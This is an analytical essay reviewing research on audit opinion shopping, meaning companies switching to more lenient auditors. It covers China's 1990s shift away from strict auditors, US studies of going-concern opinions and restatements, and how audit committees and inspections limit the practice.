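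*Goodwill impairment, auditor dismissal and opinion shopping* (Xing, Yuwen and Yang, 2023) found similar dismissals in China from 2010 to 2019 and concluded that the companies shopped for opinions with their new auditors. Yet the new auditors were of about the same quality as the old ones. A company may only need an auditor who is more lenient about one forecast, and general measures of audit quality could easily miss that.

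In both studies the company had already taken the write-down. *Avoidance of Goodwill Impairments via Auditor Choice*, by Felix and co-authors, examines whether companies change auditors in time to avoid one. According to a summary by Catholic University (2026), where Felix teaches, the study used a comparison like Lennox's to predict write-downs with and without a change of auditor. Companies that switched under certain conditions were less likely to report a write-down in the year of the change, and may have recorded smaller ones than similar companies that didn't switch.

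These predictions could be wrong, because some of the acquired businesses may have been recovering before their published figures showed it.

A separate result is harder to explain this way. Regulators' inspectors were more likely to find fault with the goodwill work of audit firms that attracted more of the apparent shoppers. Inspectors look at the auditor's files and don't rely on the researchers' model. However, they assess whether the auditor did enough work, so they can fault a firm even if the goodwill was not overstated.

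### Leaving an auditor who gave a clean opinion

Chou, Lin and Lin (2025), in *The impacts of aggressive accounting choices on auditor changes*, used data from 2002 to 2018 and found that, among US companies with favourable audit opinions, those with aggressive accounting were more likely to switch auditors. These companies tended to dismiss their auditor, rather than have it resign, and to hire a smaller firm.

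Chou and colleagues conclude that managers were looking for an auditor who would tolerate their accounting. The dismissals fit this explanation better than the alternative, that auditors were abandoning risky clients, although some dismissed auditors may have made it clear that they wanted to leave. Moving to a smaller firm is weaker evidence because companies also do this to save money.

The companies often continued their aggressive accounting under the new auditor, and investors didn't fully recognise the motive for the switch. Continuing the same accounting is consistent with opinion shopping, but the old auditor had also issued a clean opinion, so it isn't obvious what the company gained by leaving. The old auditor may have accepted some aggressive estimates and refused others. It may also have told the audit committee that it would accept a 3% allowance for bad debts this year but not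 next year. In either case, outsiders would see only that a company with a clean opinion had left an apparently tolerant auditor.

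## Company moves to more lenient auditors when auditing becomes stricter

When a rule or an inspector makes some auditors stricter, their clients can move to auditors that are still lenient. If enough of them do, the rule loses much of its effect even though every auditor obeys it. The best-known case is China in the 1990s, where the strictest audit firms lost market share after modified opinions became much more common. In several later studies, though, clients moved to auditors with a better record.

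### China's new auditing standards

In the mid-1990s, China adopted new auditing standards to make company accounts more credible. DeFond, Wong and Li (1999), in *The impact of improved auditor independence on audit market concentration in China*, found that the frequency of modified opinions then rose ninefold, as one would expect if auditors had become more independent of their clients. Large audit firms, which were the most likely to issue these opinions, lost market share after the increase. DeFond and colleagues called this a "flight from audit quality".

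They suspect that the people choosing the auditors had no reason to want independent ones. A later study, *Audit Firm Size Effects in China's Emerging Audit Market*, explains why. State bodies held about two-thirds of the shares in a typical listed company, so managers answered mainly to officials. Companies had no independent directors or audit committees to represent small investors. Until 1996, auditors ran no risk of being sued by people who had relied on a misleading report.

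Even a company selling shares to the public for the first time didn't need a respected auditor. The government rationed new shares and kept their prices so low that from 1993 to 2000 the shares rose by an average of 279% on their first day of trading. Investors would have wanted them no matter who signed the audit report.

A strict auditor therefore brought a company little benefit and could do it real harm by issuing a modified opinion. DeFond and colleagues conclude that regulation alone can't create a market that supports independent auditors. One episode is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. The standards applied to the whole country at once, so there is no comparison group of similar companies that weren't subject to them, and large audit firms could have lost market share for other reasons.

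### New listings, fees and local governments

An audit firm's market share can fall without any client leaving. Suppose large firms audit 40 of 100 listed companies. The next year 60 more companies list their shares, and 12 of them hire a large firm. The large firms' share drops from 40% to 32.5%, although they have kept every client and gained 12. China's stock market was young and growing, so new listings may explain part of the decline. (They don't make it harmless. A company that avoids strict auditors from the start is no better audited than one that leaves them.)

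Companies may also have moved to smaller auditors to save money. *Audit Firm Size Effects* found that larger Chinese audit firms charged significantly higher fees in 2001–2003. But official minimum fees limited the savings, and most firms charged little more than the minimum. Companies that changed auditors in 2001 and disclosed their fees for both years paid an average of 83,800 yuan (about $10,000) more after the change. This makes cost a less likely explanation for the 1990s but does not rule it out, because the figures come from only 85 companies, several years after the new standards.

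Local government ties are harder to separate from opinion shopping. Before 1997, government agencies had set up or sponsored almost all Chinese audit firms, and an agency could require the companies it controlled to use an audit firm it also controlled. Large audit firms could have lost clients to this protectionism even if no company was shopping for a favorable opinion.

But from 1996 to 2002, companies with qualified opinions were more likely than others to switch from a non-local auditor to a local one, and companies owned by local governments could get a better opinion by doing so. Chan, Lin and Wong (2010), in *The impact of government ownership and institutions on the reporting behavior*, found that this leniency depended on the region. Where institutions were weak, local auditors were more likely than non-local ones to give clean opinions to companies that the local government controlled.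 Political ties may therefore have made some auditors lenient, rather than being a rival explanation for why companies went to them.

### Measuring strictness and the flow of clients

Researchers have to measure how strict each audit firm is before they can tell whether clients are moving to lenient ones. The share of a firm's clients that get modified opinions isn't enough to measure strictness, because a firm with many troubled clients should issue more modified opinions.

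The usual remedy is to predict each client's chance of a modified opinion from its condition, ignoring who audits it. *Audit Firm Size Effects* adjusts for bankruptcy risk, recent losses, share-price risk, accruals and size, among other things. Adding up the predicted chances for all of a firm's clients gives the number of modified opinions an average auditor would have issued:

Strictness = (actual modified opinions − predicted modified opinions) / number of clients

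Suppose two audit firms each have 100 clients and issue 18 modified opinions. If the model predicts 12 for the first firm and 24 for the second, the first is six percentage points stricter than average and the second is six points more lenient, even though their raw rates are the same.

The second step is to follow the clients that change audit firms. For each client, the researcher subtracts the old firm's strictness from the new firm's. A negative average means that clients are moving to more lenient firms. Strictness figures from before the rule change are best, because a lenient firm that takes in many troubled clients will start issuing more modified opinions. If the model misses some of those clients' troubles, the firm will seem to have become strict.

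Researchers should also compare the flow of clients with that of earlier years, since some clients may move to smaller and more lenient firms even when auditing has not become stricter. They should count new listings and delistings separately.

A hypothetical example shows how much switching auditors can hide. Of 1,000 equally risky companies, half use strict auditors and half use lenient ones. A new rule makes both kinds of auditor stricter, and 200 companies respond by switching from strict auditors to lenient ones.

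| | Strict firms | Lenient firms | Whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients before the rule | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Modified opinions before the rule | 100 (20%) | 25 (5%) | 125 (12.5%) |
| Modified opinions after the rule, if nobody moves | 125 (25%) | 40 (8%) | 165 (16.5%) |
| Clients after 200 companies move | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Modified opinions after the rule and the moves | 75 (25%) | 56 (8%) | 131 (13.1%) |

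Stricter auditing raises the market average by 4 percentage points, but companies moving to more lenient auditors lower it by 3.4, so it rises by only 0.6 points. A regulator who looked only at the average might conclude that auditors had ignored the rule. In practice, the companies most worried about their audit opinion would be more likely to move, so these moves could remove even more warnings than in this example.

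A fall in the overall rate of modified opinions is just as hard to interpret. In China, the share of modified opinions, including unqualified opinions with explanatory notes, fell from 14.5% in 2001 to 7.5% in 2003. But the number of qualified opinions, which are more serious, rose from 11 to 21. *Audit Firm Size Effects* takes this rise as a sign that auditors hadn't lowered their standards. That seems reasonable, but 21 opinions are too few to show whether some troubled companies had moved to more lenient auditors.

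### Whether the Chinese flight ended

By the early 2000s, many of the conditions behind companies' moves to more lenient auditors had changed. The government had cut audit firms' ties to its agencies, and it no longer set prices or quotas for new shares. From 1996 to 2002, private owners took control of at least 200 state-controlled listed companies. The share of listed companies with an independent director rose from 27.6% in 2001 to 99.6% in 2003. New court rulings made it easier for investors to sue over false accounts, though most of the early cases stalled.

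*Audit Firm Size Effects* studied 3,044 yearly observations from 2001 to 2003 and found that larger audit firms were still more likely to issue modified opinions, after adjusting for client risk. The paper concludes that the move away from large firms had stopped or even reversed. This finding alone can't show that, because large firms were also stricter while they were losing market share.

The paper's market-share figures are more relevant but mixed. The ten largest firms' share of listed clients rose from 23.8% to 29.2% over the period, but their share of audit fees fell from 45.8% to 38.1%. The rise in client share is consistent with a reversal, but also with a wave of mergers, which had helped cut the number of firms licensed to audit listed companies from 106 in 1999 to 72 in 2002. A merger gives the combined firm a larger market share even if no company chooses to switch auditors.

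Not all state-owned companies had come to want large auditors. In *State ownership, the institutional environment, and auditor choice*, Wang, Wong and Xia (2008) found that companies controlled by provincial, city and county governments were more likely than private ones to hire small auditors from their own region. In 2003, 62% of 479 state-owned companies did so, according to a description of the research in the Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Annual Report 2005–06*. Small local firms questioned their clients' accounts less often, and local officials pressed them for clean opinions that would help companies issue shares.

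The preference was weaker in regions with better-developed institutions. Wang and colleagues offer three explanations: state-owned companies had little need for a large or outside auditor, small local firms knew local business better, and some companies wanted an auditor who would collude with them. Only the last is opinion shopping, and it probably does not explain all of the preference.

### When clients move towards better auditors

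Auditing in the US suddenly became stricter when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act introduced internal-control opinions. *Auditor Realignments Accompanying Implementation of SOX 404 ICFR Reporting Requirements* (Ettredge, Heintz and colleagues, 2011) covers the first four years. Companies that received adverse opinions dismissed their auditors more often, but they were also more likely than companies with favourable opinions to move to a Big 4 firm or an industry specialist, unlike the move to lenient auditors in China. Those that hired a specialist were more likely to get a better internal-control opinion the next year.

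Ettredge and colleagues think these companies were trying to improve their reporting. That is plausible, but the study only compares them with companies that had favourable opinions. If many companies with favourable opinions were leaving the Big 4 to save money, these companies could seem more interested in quality just because fewer of them did so. The average result is also consistent with a minority having sought more lenient auditors, as Newton and colleagues found among companies that stood to gain by leaving a Big 4 firm.

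Clients have also responded to public reports on auditors. Before the PCAOB existed, American audit firms reviewed each other's work and published the results. Hilary and Lennox (2005) found that firms gained clients after a clean review and lost clients after a modified or adverse one. Some audit firms avoided this scrutiny, much as companies avoid strict auditors. Once PCAOB inspections had begun, the firms with the worst reviews were the most likely to drop out of the review programme.

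The PCAOB also inspects audit firms in other countries, so researchers could compare inspected and uninspected firms within the same country. Aobdia and Shroff (2017), in *Regulatory oversight and auditor market share*, found that inspected firms gained 4% to 6% in market share from their competitors after their inspection reports came out. The gains were much smaller for firms with many deficient audits. If clients mainly wanted lenient auditors, we would expect inspected firms to lose market share, because inspection gives them more reason to be strict. We would also expect firms with many deficient audits to do better than other inspected firms, because deficient audits suggest leniency.

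Companies probably value inspected auditors because investors do. *Public Audit Oversight* found that share prices responded more strongly to US companies' earnings news after PCAOB oversight began. The study used differences in when the new regime reached companies, which depended on their fiscal years, their auditors and the order of inspections. The stronger response suggests that investors found the earnings figures more believable, which would benefit managers with good news to report.

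Chinese state-owned companies have also behaved differently since the 1990s. In 2009, China's National Audit Office began regularly inspecting companies under the central government and publishing the accounting irregularities it found, along with the companies' names. *The Effect of Regulatory Oversight on Auditors* (Huang, 2021) compares the exposed companies with similar state-owned companies from 2009 to 2017, using 1,681 yearly observations. After the reports, the exposed companies were about 11% more likely to change auditors, and their audit fees rose by about 6%. By Huang's measures, their audits improved, most when they moved from a small firm to a large, well-known one. Other clients of the same auditors were also more likely to leave them.

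This is only partly the reverse of the 1990s flight, because the auditors then had become stricter, whereas the auditors in Huang's study had just been shown to have missed something. A state-owned company in that position needs to replace its auditor to keep up appearances, and its owners may order the change. Its accounts could also have improved because managers who had been caught once were being careful. But the moves to larger firms, and the departures of clients that hadn't been exposed themselves, suggest that some companies wanted better auditing.

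Erinc's doctoral thesis links auditor dismissals to inspection findings about the client's own misconduct. The pattern seems to come from companies with powerful finance chiefs, and the dismissals helped these companies avoid lawsuits, at least for a while. An auditor that inspectors have criticised for missing something will presumably look harder at it the next year, which gives a client with something to hide a new reason to leave.

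### Why most clients stay

Most companies stay with their auditors, even strict or discredited ones. CUHK Business School's *Why do clients stay with embroiled audit firms?* describes a study of US-listed companies by Zhao Meiling and colleagues, which found that around 90% of clients stayed with an audit office after a scandal had damaged its reputation. Zhao says they stay because changing auditors often costs more than it is worth.

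The remaining 10% may have changed auditors for reasons other than the scandal. Choi and colleagues found that about 8% of US companies changed auditors in an ordinary year. The two samples differ, so the gap between 8% and 10% means little, but most clients clearly stay with an audit office after a scandal there.

Companies that kept their auditor published 5% to 10% more forecasts of their own results to reassure investors, while companies that switched auditors showed no such increase. According to CUHK Business School, the extra forecasts reduced the damage to their share prices and in some cases cancelled it. This suggests that investors held the tainted auditor against its clients, and that managers who kept it weren't necessarily indifferent to audit quality, because publishing forecasts was cheaper than switching.

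How much detail the public gets also matters. Huang cites Lennox and Pittman, who found that US companies pay little attention to PCAOB inspection reports when choosing auditors. Huang suggests two reasons: the reports contain little detail about individual audits, and changing auditors is expensive in a market that the Big 4 dominate. In China, the National Audit Office described each problem in detail, and companies had many other audit firms to choose from.

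### Opening the market to more audit firms

China gave listed companies even more choice of auditor in March 2020, when a new securities law let audit firms work for them after registering, without needing government approval. The number of firms in the market grew from 40 to 116 by April 2023, so any company that wanted a more lenient auditor had more firms to approach.

Zhang and Balia (2024), in *Relaxation of Access Regulations for Securities Audit and Audit Quality*, found that audits improved instead. They studied 23,347 yearly observations from 2016 to 2022 and measured quality by discretionary accruals, with smaller accruals indicating better audits. As a further check, they used Big 4 clients as a comparison group, reasoning that new competitors threatened the Big 4 less.

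Their evidence doesn't rule out that some companies moved to more lenient auditors. They excluded companies that the exchanges had marked for special treatment because of repeated losses or other serious trouble, and those are among the most likely to want a lenient auditor. Average quality could also have risen even if a few hundred doubtful companies moved to the new firms, and they didn't track clients that switched auditors. The pandemic began in the same year as the new law, and it may have affected Big 4 clients, which tend to be large, differently from other companies.

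Regulators have since pushed some audit firms out again. In *Rankings report* (2026), a trade-press survey of the Chinese profession, Crowe China Group president Kaylee Yang says 102 firms remained registered by May 2026. Ten had withdrawn voluntarily within the past year, and regulators had banned one. Yang attributes the departures to tougher enforcement.

### When leaving a strict auditor pays

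Whether a stricter rule causes a flight depends on how it changes the gap between auditors. For a company with a strict auditor, roughly:

Gain from leaving = (chance of a modified opinion from the strict auditor − chance from the lenient one) × cost of a modified opinion − cost of switching − cost of investors' distrust of the lenient auditor

In the same made-up market, suppose a modified opinion costs a company $2 million. Before the rule, the chance of receiving one is 20% from a strict firm and 5% from a lenient one, so moving to a lenient firm saves $300,000 on average. After the rule, the chances are 25% and 8%, and the saving rises to $340,000. If switching and investors' distrust together cost $320,000, the company stays with its auditor under the old rule and leaves under the new one. If both kinds of firm had become stricter by five points, the gap would still be 15 points and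 the company would have no new reason to leave.

A stricter standard can push companies toward more lenient auditors even if it applies equally to every auditor and they all tighten in proportion. If a ninefold increase takes a strict auditor's rate from 1% to 9% and a lenient auditor's from 0.5% to 4.5%, the gap between them grows from 0.5 to 4.5 percentage points. Something like this may have happened in China.

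Legal liability can narrow the gap, because lenient auditors have the most to fear from lawsuits over failed companies. This works only if investors can sue in practice, which they couldn't in China when the new standards arrived. Partners' personal liability may have the same effect. Some shareholders may value it, since Chinese companies in which other companies and institutions held more shares were more likely to choose a partnership as their auditor.

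Investors' distrust was close to zero in China in the mid-1990s because the state owned most shares and new shares sold easily. In the United States, distrust can be strong enough that a company gains by moving to a stricter auditor, even if that raises its chance of a modified opinion.

Companies move more readily to either more lenient or stricter auditors when switching costs are low. In the early 2000s, the ten largest audit firms in China audited only about 30% of listed companies, while the Big 4 alone audited 78% in the United States. Having many auditors to choose from made it easier for Chinese companies to escape strict ones in the 1990s, and later for the companies in Huang's study to replace auditors that had failed them.

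## Judging whether a successful switch did harm

A company that leaves a strict auditor and gets a clean opinion may have escaped a warning that investors needed, or one that was wrong. An honest auditor who misjudges the company misleads investors as much as a compliant one does, so the new auditor's motive doesn't show whether the switch did harm. Researchers look at whether the company later failed or had to correct its accounts, how large its discretionary accruals were after the switch, and what it paid for the audit.

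### What each measure can show

A clean opinion on a company that soon fails counts as a Type II error, but one outcome is weak evidence about an auditor's judgement. If there was a one-in-three chance that a bank would refuse to renew a company's loan, a going-concern opinion was reasonable even if the bank then renewed it. Researchers therefore compare failure rates across many companies.

These comparisons tend to make lenient auditors look better than they should. *There's No Place Like Home*, a study of what influences going-concern opinions, cites research in which only 10% of the companies that received such an opinion filed for bankruptcy within a year. If 100 of these companies, chosen at random, received clean opinions instead, about 90 of those opinions would look like corrections of mistaken warnings. Bankruptcy filings also miss other kinds of failure. Burks and Stevens (2022),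 cited in *Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year‐end audit fieldwork*, found that companies that dismissed their auditor between year-end and the filing of the annual report were more likely to be delisted later.

A restatement is clearer evidence, as long as one checks which auditor approved the faulty accounts. The new auditor missed something if it approved them, but it may have found the error if the old auditor did.

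A company with high accruals after a switch may already have had them before it. Chou and colleagues found that companies with aggressive accounting often continue it under the next auditor, so researchers need to measure how accruals changed as well as how large they are.

Higher fees are ambiguous too, because a risky client pays more even for an honest audit.

### The 2014 working paper

Choi and colleagues made the fullest attempt to assess the harm, using all of these measures over a series of papers. In the 2014 working paper, they applied Lennox's method to 2,524 auditor switches. They counted a switch as shopping if their model predicted a lower chance of a going-concern opinion from the new auditor than from the old one. By that rule, 1,004 switches (40%) were shopping.

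| | Shopping group | Other switchers |
|---|---|---|
| Switches | 1,004 | 1,520 |
| Going-concern opinion the year before | 462 (46%) | 92 (6%) |
| Of those, clean opinion from the new auditor | 83 (18%) | 16 (17%) |
| Clean opinion the year before | 542 | 1,428 |
| Of those, going-concern opinion from the new auditor | 95 (18%) | 122 (9%) |
| All going-concern opinions from the new auditor | 474 (47%) | 198 (13%) |

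Among companies that had a going-concern opinion, the shopping group and the other switchers lost it at almost the same rate. Choi and colleagues point out that 8.3% of the shopping group went from a going-concern opinion to a clean one, compared with 1.1% of the other switchers, but a much larger share of the shopping group had a going-concern opinion to begin with.

Nearly half of the companies in the shopping group received a going-concern opinion from their new auditor. The results on accruals, restatements and fees cover the whole group, so they describe what followed apparent attempts at opinion shopping, whether or not the attempts succeeded.

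With other variables at their averages, discretionary accruals, ignoring their direction, were 8.9% of total assets in the shopping group and 4.0% for other switchers. The other switchers' accruals were no different from those of companies that kept their auditor.

The direction of the accruals is a problem for this result. A permissive auditor should mainly let companies overstate profit, but the excess was 7.6% of assets among companies whose accruals lowered profit and 3.1% among those whose accruals raised it. Choi and colleagues suggest that some companies took a "big bath", recording as many losses as possible at once so that later years would look better. Ordinary write-offs at failing companies would produce the same pattern. The accruals model adjusts for losses, cash flow and size, but not for the previous year's going-concern opinion, which 46% of the shopping group had received,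 compared with 6% of the other switchers.

When Choi and colleagues measured the change in accruals from the year before, the excess fell to 3.0% of assets and was significant only at the 10% level. This comparison is fairer because it removes whatever was already unusual about a company under its old auditor.

The restatement result avoids the accruals model. It counts later corrections of the accounts that the new auditor approved, and these were more common in the shopping group than among other switchers. To see the size of the effect, suppose that 10% of companies that kept their auditor later restated. The estimates then imply about 8% for other switchers and 12% for the shopping group. More than half of the gap between the two groups of switchers comes from how rarely the other switchers restated. The paper doesn't test whether the shopping group restated significantly more often than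 companies that kept their auditor. (It reports a test on both coefficients, but the p-value is the one for a test of whether either differs from zero.)

The shopping group paid about 6% more for the audit than other switchers, or 13% more when the comparison left out companies that kept their auditor. Their fees also rose 8% to 10% more from the year before.

Choi and colleagues conclude that the new auditors were less independent. They reject the idea that the higher fees covered extra work, because extra work should have improved the accounts. But an auditor can also charge more for risk without doing more work, a possibility the paper mentions. The higher fees are better evidence against the winner's-curse explanation, in which a badly informed auditor wins a risky client with a low bid.

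The results held when Choi and colleagues left out auditor resignations, and when they looked only at loss-making companies. When they compared the shopping group with companies that closely resembled it, the difference in accruals remained among switchers, but the difference in fees was no longer significant at the 5% level.

### What 57% means

In their published article, *Opinion shopping to avoid going concern audit opinion and subsequent audit quality* (Chung, Sonu and colleagues, 2019), the same four researchers narrowed the study to distressed companies, meaning those with a net loss or negative operating cash flow. The article covers 11,628 yearly observations of about 3,560 US companies from 2004 to 2012 and also includes shopping by companies that kept their auditor.

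According to the American Accounting Association, about 57% of the companies shopped for opinions. The study counts a company as a shopper whenever its actual choice, to switch auditors or to stay, had the lower predicted risk of a going-concern opinion. Each company has only two choices, so many will make the lower-risk one without thinking about the opinion. The 57% figure therefore doesn't show that opinion shopping is normal for companies in trouble.

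Suppose that nobody shops, and that whether a company switches has nothing to do with the predicted risk. Let s be the share of companies that switch, and g the share that would lower their predicted risk by switching. Then:

Share counted as shoppers = s × g + (1 − s) × (1 − g)

In the 2014 working paper, 8.3% of companies switched auditors in a given year, and switching lowered the predicted risk for 39.8% of those companies. If choices are random, switching should lower it for the same share of all companies. The expected share of companies making the choice with the lower predicted risk is then 0.083 × 0.398 + 0.917 × 0.602, or about 58.5%. The published share is 57%.

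| Share of companies that would lower their predicted risk by switching | Share counted as shoppers if choices are random |
|---|---|
| 30% | 67% |
| 40% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% |

The distressed companies in the 2019 article will have had somewhat different values of s and g, so the close match is partly luck. But one would expect a figure near 57% if no company had ever shopped. In the calculation, about 94% of the supposed shoppers had kept their auditor.

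This doesn't show that nobody shopped. The evidence for shopping is that companies switched more often when the model predicted a larger gain, and that link is very strong in the 2014 working paper. Part of the link probably has a cause other than shopping. The predicted gain is larger when the auditor has been in place for a short time, and companies also switch more often when tenure is short. The switching model leaves out both tenure and the previous year's opinion, so predicted gain and switching could be linked without any shopping.

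Two articles by the same researchers reach different conclusions about how opinion shopping has changed over time. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on Clients’ Audit Opinion Shopping Behavior*, compared 2001 with 2004 and 2005 and found less shopping after the act. The 2019 article used more years of data and found that shopping fell sharply from 2004 to 2006 and then returned to its earlier level, so the 2016 article had captured only the temporary decline.

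### Warnings that investors didn't get

In the 2019 article, 16% of the shoppers received a going-concern opinion, compared with 28% of the other companies. The way the study sorts companies would produce a gap even if shopping had no effect, so the difference alone doesn't show that shopping had a large benefit.

Lennox's US estimates imply a simple version of the rule, in which a company counts as a shopper if it stays with its auditor after a clean opinion or leaves after a modified one. Applied to the 30,333 cases in the 2014 working paper, this rule gives a going-concern rate of 6% for "shoppers" and 53% for everyone else. Opinions tend to repeat, and the rule counts most companies with a clean record as shoppers. The 2019 article's rule uses more information and gives a much smaller gap, but it still relies partly on the previous year's opinion.

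The bankruptcies are more informative. Of the 142 companies that filed for bankruptcy, 45% of the shoppers had received a clean opinion beforehand, compared with 19% of the others. The association doesn't report how many of the 142 were shoppers. If the share was 57%, as in the whole sample, about 36 of 81 shoppers failed without a warning. At the other companies' rate, about 15 would have, which would mean roughly 21 missing warnings over nine years.

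Those 21 have to be weighed against the false alarms that shopping may have prevented. If the shoppers had received going-concern opinions at the 28% rate, they would have had about 800 more, and only about one in 40 of those would have gone to a company that then filed for bankruptcy. These figures are too favorable to shopping, because much of the 800 comes from how the study sorts companies and because companies can fail without filing for bankruptcy. Taken at face value, though, they would mean that shopping did more good than harm if a missed bankruptcy is less than about 40 times as bad as a false alarm. A higher rate of missed failures therefore can't show whether shopping did harm overall without a count of the false alarms.

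Restatements don't involve this trade-off. No investor is better off because a company published wrong accounts.

### Only the companies that switched did worse

Chung and colleagues found more Type II errors and more restatements among companies that shopped by switching auditors, but not among those that shopped by keeping theirs. There was already a hint of this in the working paper, where companies that kept their auditor after a going-concern opinion, when staying was the better choice under the model, had better accounts and lower fees than companies that had not received such an opinion.

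This asymmetry is the most useful result in the series. A lenient but honest auditor should miss more failures among new and long-standing clients alike, so leniency alone should have made both kinds of shopper do worse. Something about the switch itself, or about the companies that switch, must also matter.

The researchers' explanation, quoted by the American Accounting Association, is that a new auditor is easier to pressure because it needs to keep the client long enough to recover its start-up costs. A company that accepts the cost of switching probably also wants the better opinion badly and will push harder for it. This is plausible, though Nwaeze found that disputes between companies and auditors tend to come early in the relationship, which suggests that many new auditors do resist.

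A new auditor may also miss problems because it doesn't know the company yet, as Lennox found in Britain. Or the companies that switched may have had worse accounts to begin with. In the first case the switch would still harm investors, but in the second it might have made no difference.

Another, more mundane explanation for the asymmetry is that most companies in the group that shopped by staying must never have considered another auditor, so there is no reason to expect anything unusual about their accounts. If a few companies in the group had kept a compliant auditor on purpose, or had threatened a strict one until it gave way, their effect would not be visible in the average. The result therefore doesn't show that deliberately keeping a friendly auditor is harmless.

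The finding about missed failures also depends on few cases. In the working paper, 8% of all companies had a new auditor, and 17% of those with a going-concern opinion did. If the 142 bankrupt companies switched at a rate between those two, only 12 to 24 of them had switched, and not all of those would count as shoppers.

### Restatements soon after a change of auditor

Auditor changes are much more common before serious restatements than in general. PCAOB staff figures for 2005 to 2024, published in *Data Points* (2025), cover restatements serious enough to need their own announcement on Form 8-K. On average, 29% of companies that announced one had changed auditors in the year before, compared with a yearly average of 11% for all companies.

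About 3% of companies announced such a restatement each year. Combining the averages gives a rough chance of announcing one of 8% for companies that had changed auditors within the past year and 2.4% for those that had not. A recent change is therefore a useful warning sign, but this doesn't show that switching auditors causes misstatements.

The main reason is that the figures include auditor changes made in the year before a company announces a restatement, and the error may be much older. Suppose a company records false sales in 2022 and its auditor approves the accounts. The company changes auditors in June 2024, the new auditor questions the sales, and the company announces a restatement in November. This counts as a restatement after an auditor change, even though the old auditor missed the error and the new one found it.

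*Changing Auditors?* (Dunshee, 2025) quotes Dan Goelzer, a former PCAOB board member, who thinks a new auditor usually takes a fresh look and has no reason to protect its predecessor's mistakes.

*Re-doing the audit* (Cho, Lennox and Li, 2024) provides direct evidence from 5,299 auditor changes between 2005 and 2022. In 748 of them (14%), the new auditor audited the previous year's accounts again. Companies later restated the last accounts the old auditor had audited in 13.8% of those cases, compared with 6.0% of the others. The difference remained after adjusting for company size, losses and earlier restatements. Cho and colleagues are cautious about attributing it to the repeat audits, because new auditors tend to repeat audits they already doubt.

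New auditors also have something to gain from finding the previous auditor's errors, which is the opposite of what a company shopping for a lenient auditor would want. They were more likely to repeat the previous auditor's audit when the two firms had often exchanged clients, and they won more of that auditor's clients afterwards.

Repeating the previous year's audit is a limited safeguard. The Big 4 did this for only about 3% of their new clients. New auditors were also no more likely to do it after a company had disclosed a disagreement with its old auditor, which is when investors would most want a second look.

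Accounting problems can also lead to both the auditor change and the restatement. In 17.3% of the auditor changes, the company had announced a restatement in the year before it appointed the new auditor, so errors often come to light before the switch. An auditor that suspects false accounts may resign, leaving its successor to confirm the problem.

### How strong is the case for benign switching?

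In Lu's model, the incoming auditor does better work than the outgoing one, which is hard to reconcile with the restatements that Chung and colleagues found among companies that switched auditors. The model shows that opinion shopping doesn't have to damage audits, but it can't show how often real auditors behave as it assumes.

Chen and colleagues' study of office switches is a more serious challenge, because it also used Lennox's method and found that successful shoppers had better earnings quality than unsuccessful ones. Both sets of results can be right, because an audit firm is still responsible for a client that only changes offices. In the 2019 article, the audit firms that took on more switching shoppers tended to be outside the Big 4, with weaker reputations and less money to lose in a lawsuit.

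Those firms and offices also did poorer audits for their other clients. This is probably the best evidence of harm in the series, because the switching company's own troubles can't explain poor audits of other companies. It agrees with what *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors* found about profit-raising changes in accounting estimates among the incoming auditors' other clients. But such firms may attract weak companies of every kind, which would make their audits look worse than they are.

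The case for harm is strongest when a company leaves its audit firm after a going-concern opinion and hires a smaller firm that takes on many such clients. It is weakest when a company moves between two offices of the same large firm.

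## Rules against opinion shopping and how well they work

Disclosure rules let a company choose its auditor freely but require it to inform investors afterwards. Other rules restrict the choice by giving it to independent directors, requiring the outgoing and incoming auditors to talk before a switch, setting a minimum or maximum term for the auditor, or letting a regulator make the appointment. Inspections and penalties target the auditor and make leniency riskier.

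Any rule that makes shopping harder can also trap a company with an auditor that is wrong, slow or overpriced.

### Giving the choice to the audit committee

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, stock exchanges may list only companies whose audit committees control the relationship with the auditor. The SEC rule that implements this, eCFR's *§ 240.10A-3 Listing standards relating to audit committees*, makes the committee "directly responsible" for appointing, paying, keeping and overseeing the auditor. The committee must also resolve disagreements between managers and the auditor over the accounts. The auditor reports to the committee, and the company must pay whatever audit fee the committee sets.

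Every member of the audit committee must be an independent director. Someone who takes consulting fees from the company doesn't qualify, nor does an affiliate, such as a person who controls the company. So a finance chief who wants a 3% allowance for bad debts, when the auditor insists on 6%, has to persuade directors who don't work for the company.

The rule covers only listed companies, so an unlisted company that files accounts with the SEC can still let its managers choose the auditor. Newly listed companies have up to a year to make the whole committee independent. Independence is defined in terms of money and control, so an old friend of the chief executive can qualify.

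Lennox studied audit committees before the Act, when managers could still dismiss an auditor without the committee's consent. The data cover 684 dismissals from 1996 to 1998 at companies that had a committee. Lennox classed 98 of them as opinion shopping, which means only that the company had received a modified opinion the year before. Committees approved 37 of these 98 dismissals (37.8%) and 379 of the other 586 (64.7%), so they were less willing to approve dismissing an auditor who had just issued a modified opinion.

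Some committees that didn't approve a dismissal took no part in the decision, so a missing approval isn't always an objection. Lennox tried to distinguish objection from absence by counting meetings. Committees met more often in the year of a dismissal, and no less often when the dismissal looked like opinion shopping, so Lennox concludes that they were taking part and objecting. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because the committee of a company in financial trouble has many other reasons to meet.

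Lennox also reports that independent members were more likely to leave a committee that disapproved of shopping. The test predicts disapproval from how much the company stood to gain by switching, not from the committees' recorded decisions, so it shows only that independent members left more often when a company dismissed its auditor after a modified opinion. They may have resigned in protest, or managers may have pushed them out. Directors who didn't sit on the committee were no more likely to leave, which counts against the explanation that members wanted to get away from a failing company.

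Lennox's sample contains only dismissals that went ahead. It leaves out committees that objected and got managers to back down, because their companies had no dismissal to report.

Under the Act, a listed company would have needed its audit committee's agreement to make any of the 61 apparent shopping dismissals that had no recorded approval. But tests on later data suggest that shopping continued for both going-concern opinions (Chung and colleagues) and internal-control opinions (Newton and colleagues). These tests have the same weaknesses as Lennox's method. They also can't isolate the effect of the committees, because the Act created the PCAOB and the internal-control opinion as well.

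One reason that shopping could survive is that a formally independent committee may still defer to managers. Berglund, Draeger and Sterin (2022), in *Management’s Undue Influence over Audit Committee Members*, compared how long executives and committee members had served, on the theory that long-serving executives have more influence over newer directors. Where managers had more influence by this measure, distressed companies received fewer going-concern opinions and shopped more. (Long-serving executives may also run sounder companies, which would explain some of the missing warnings but not the shopping.)

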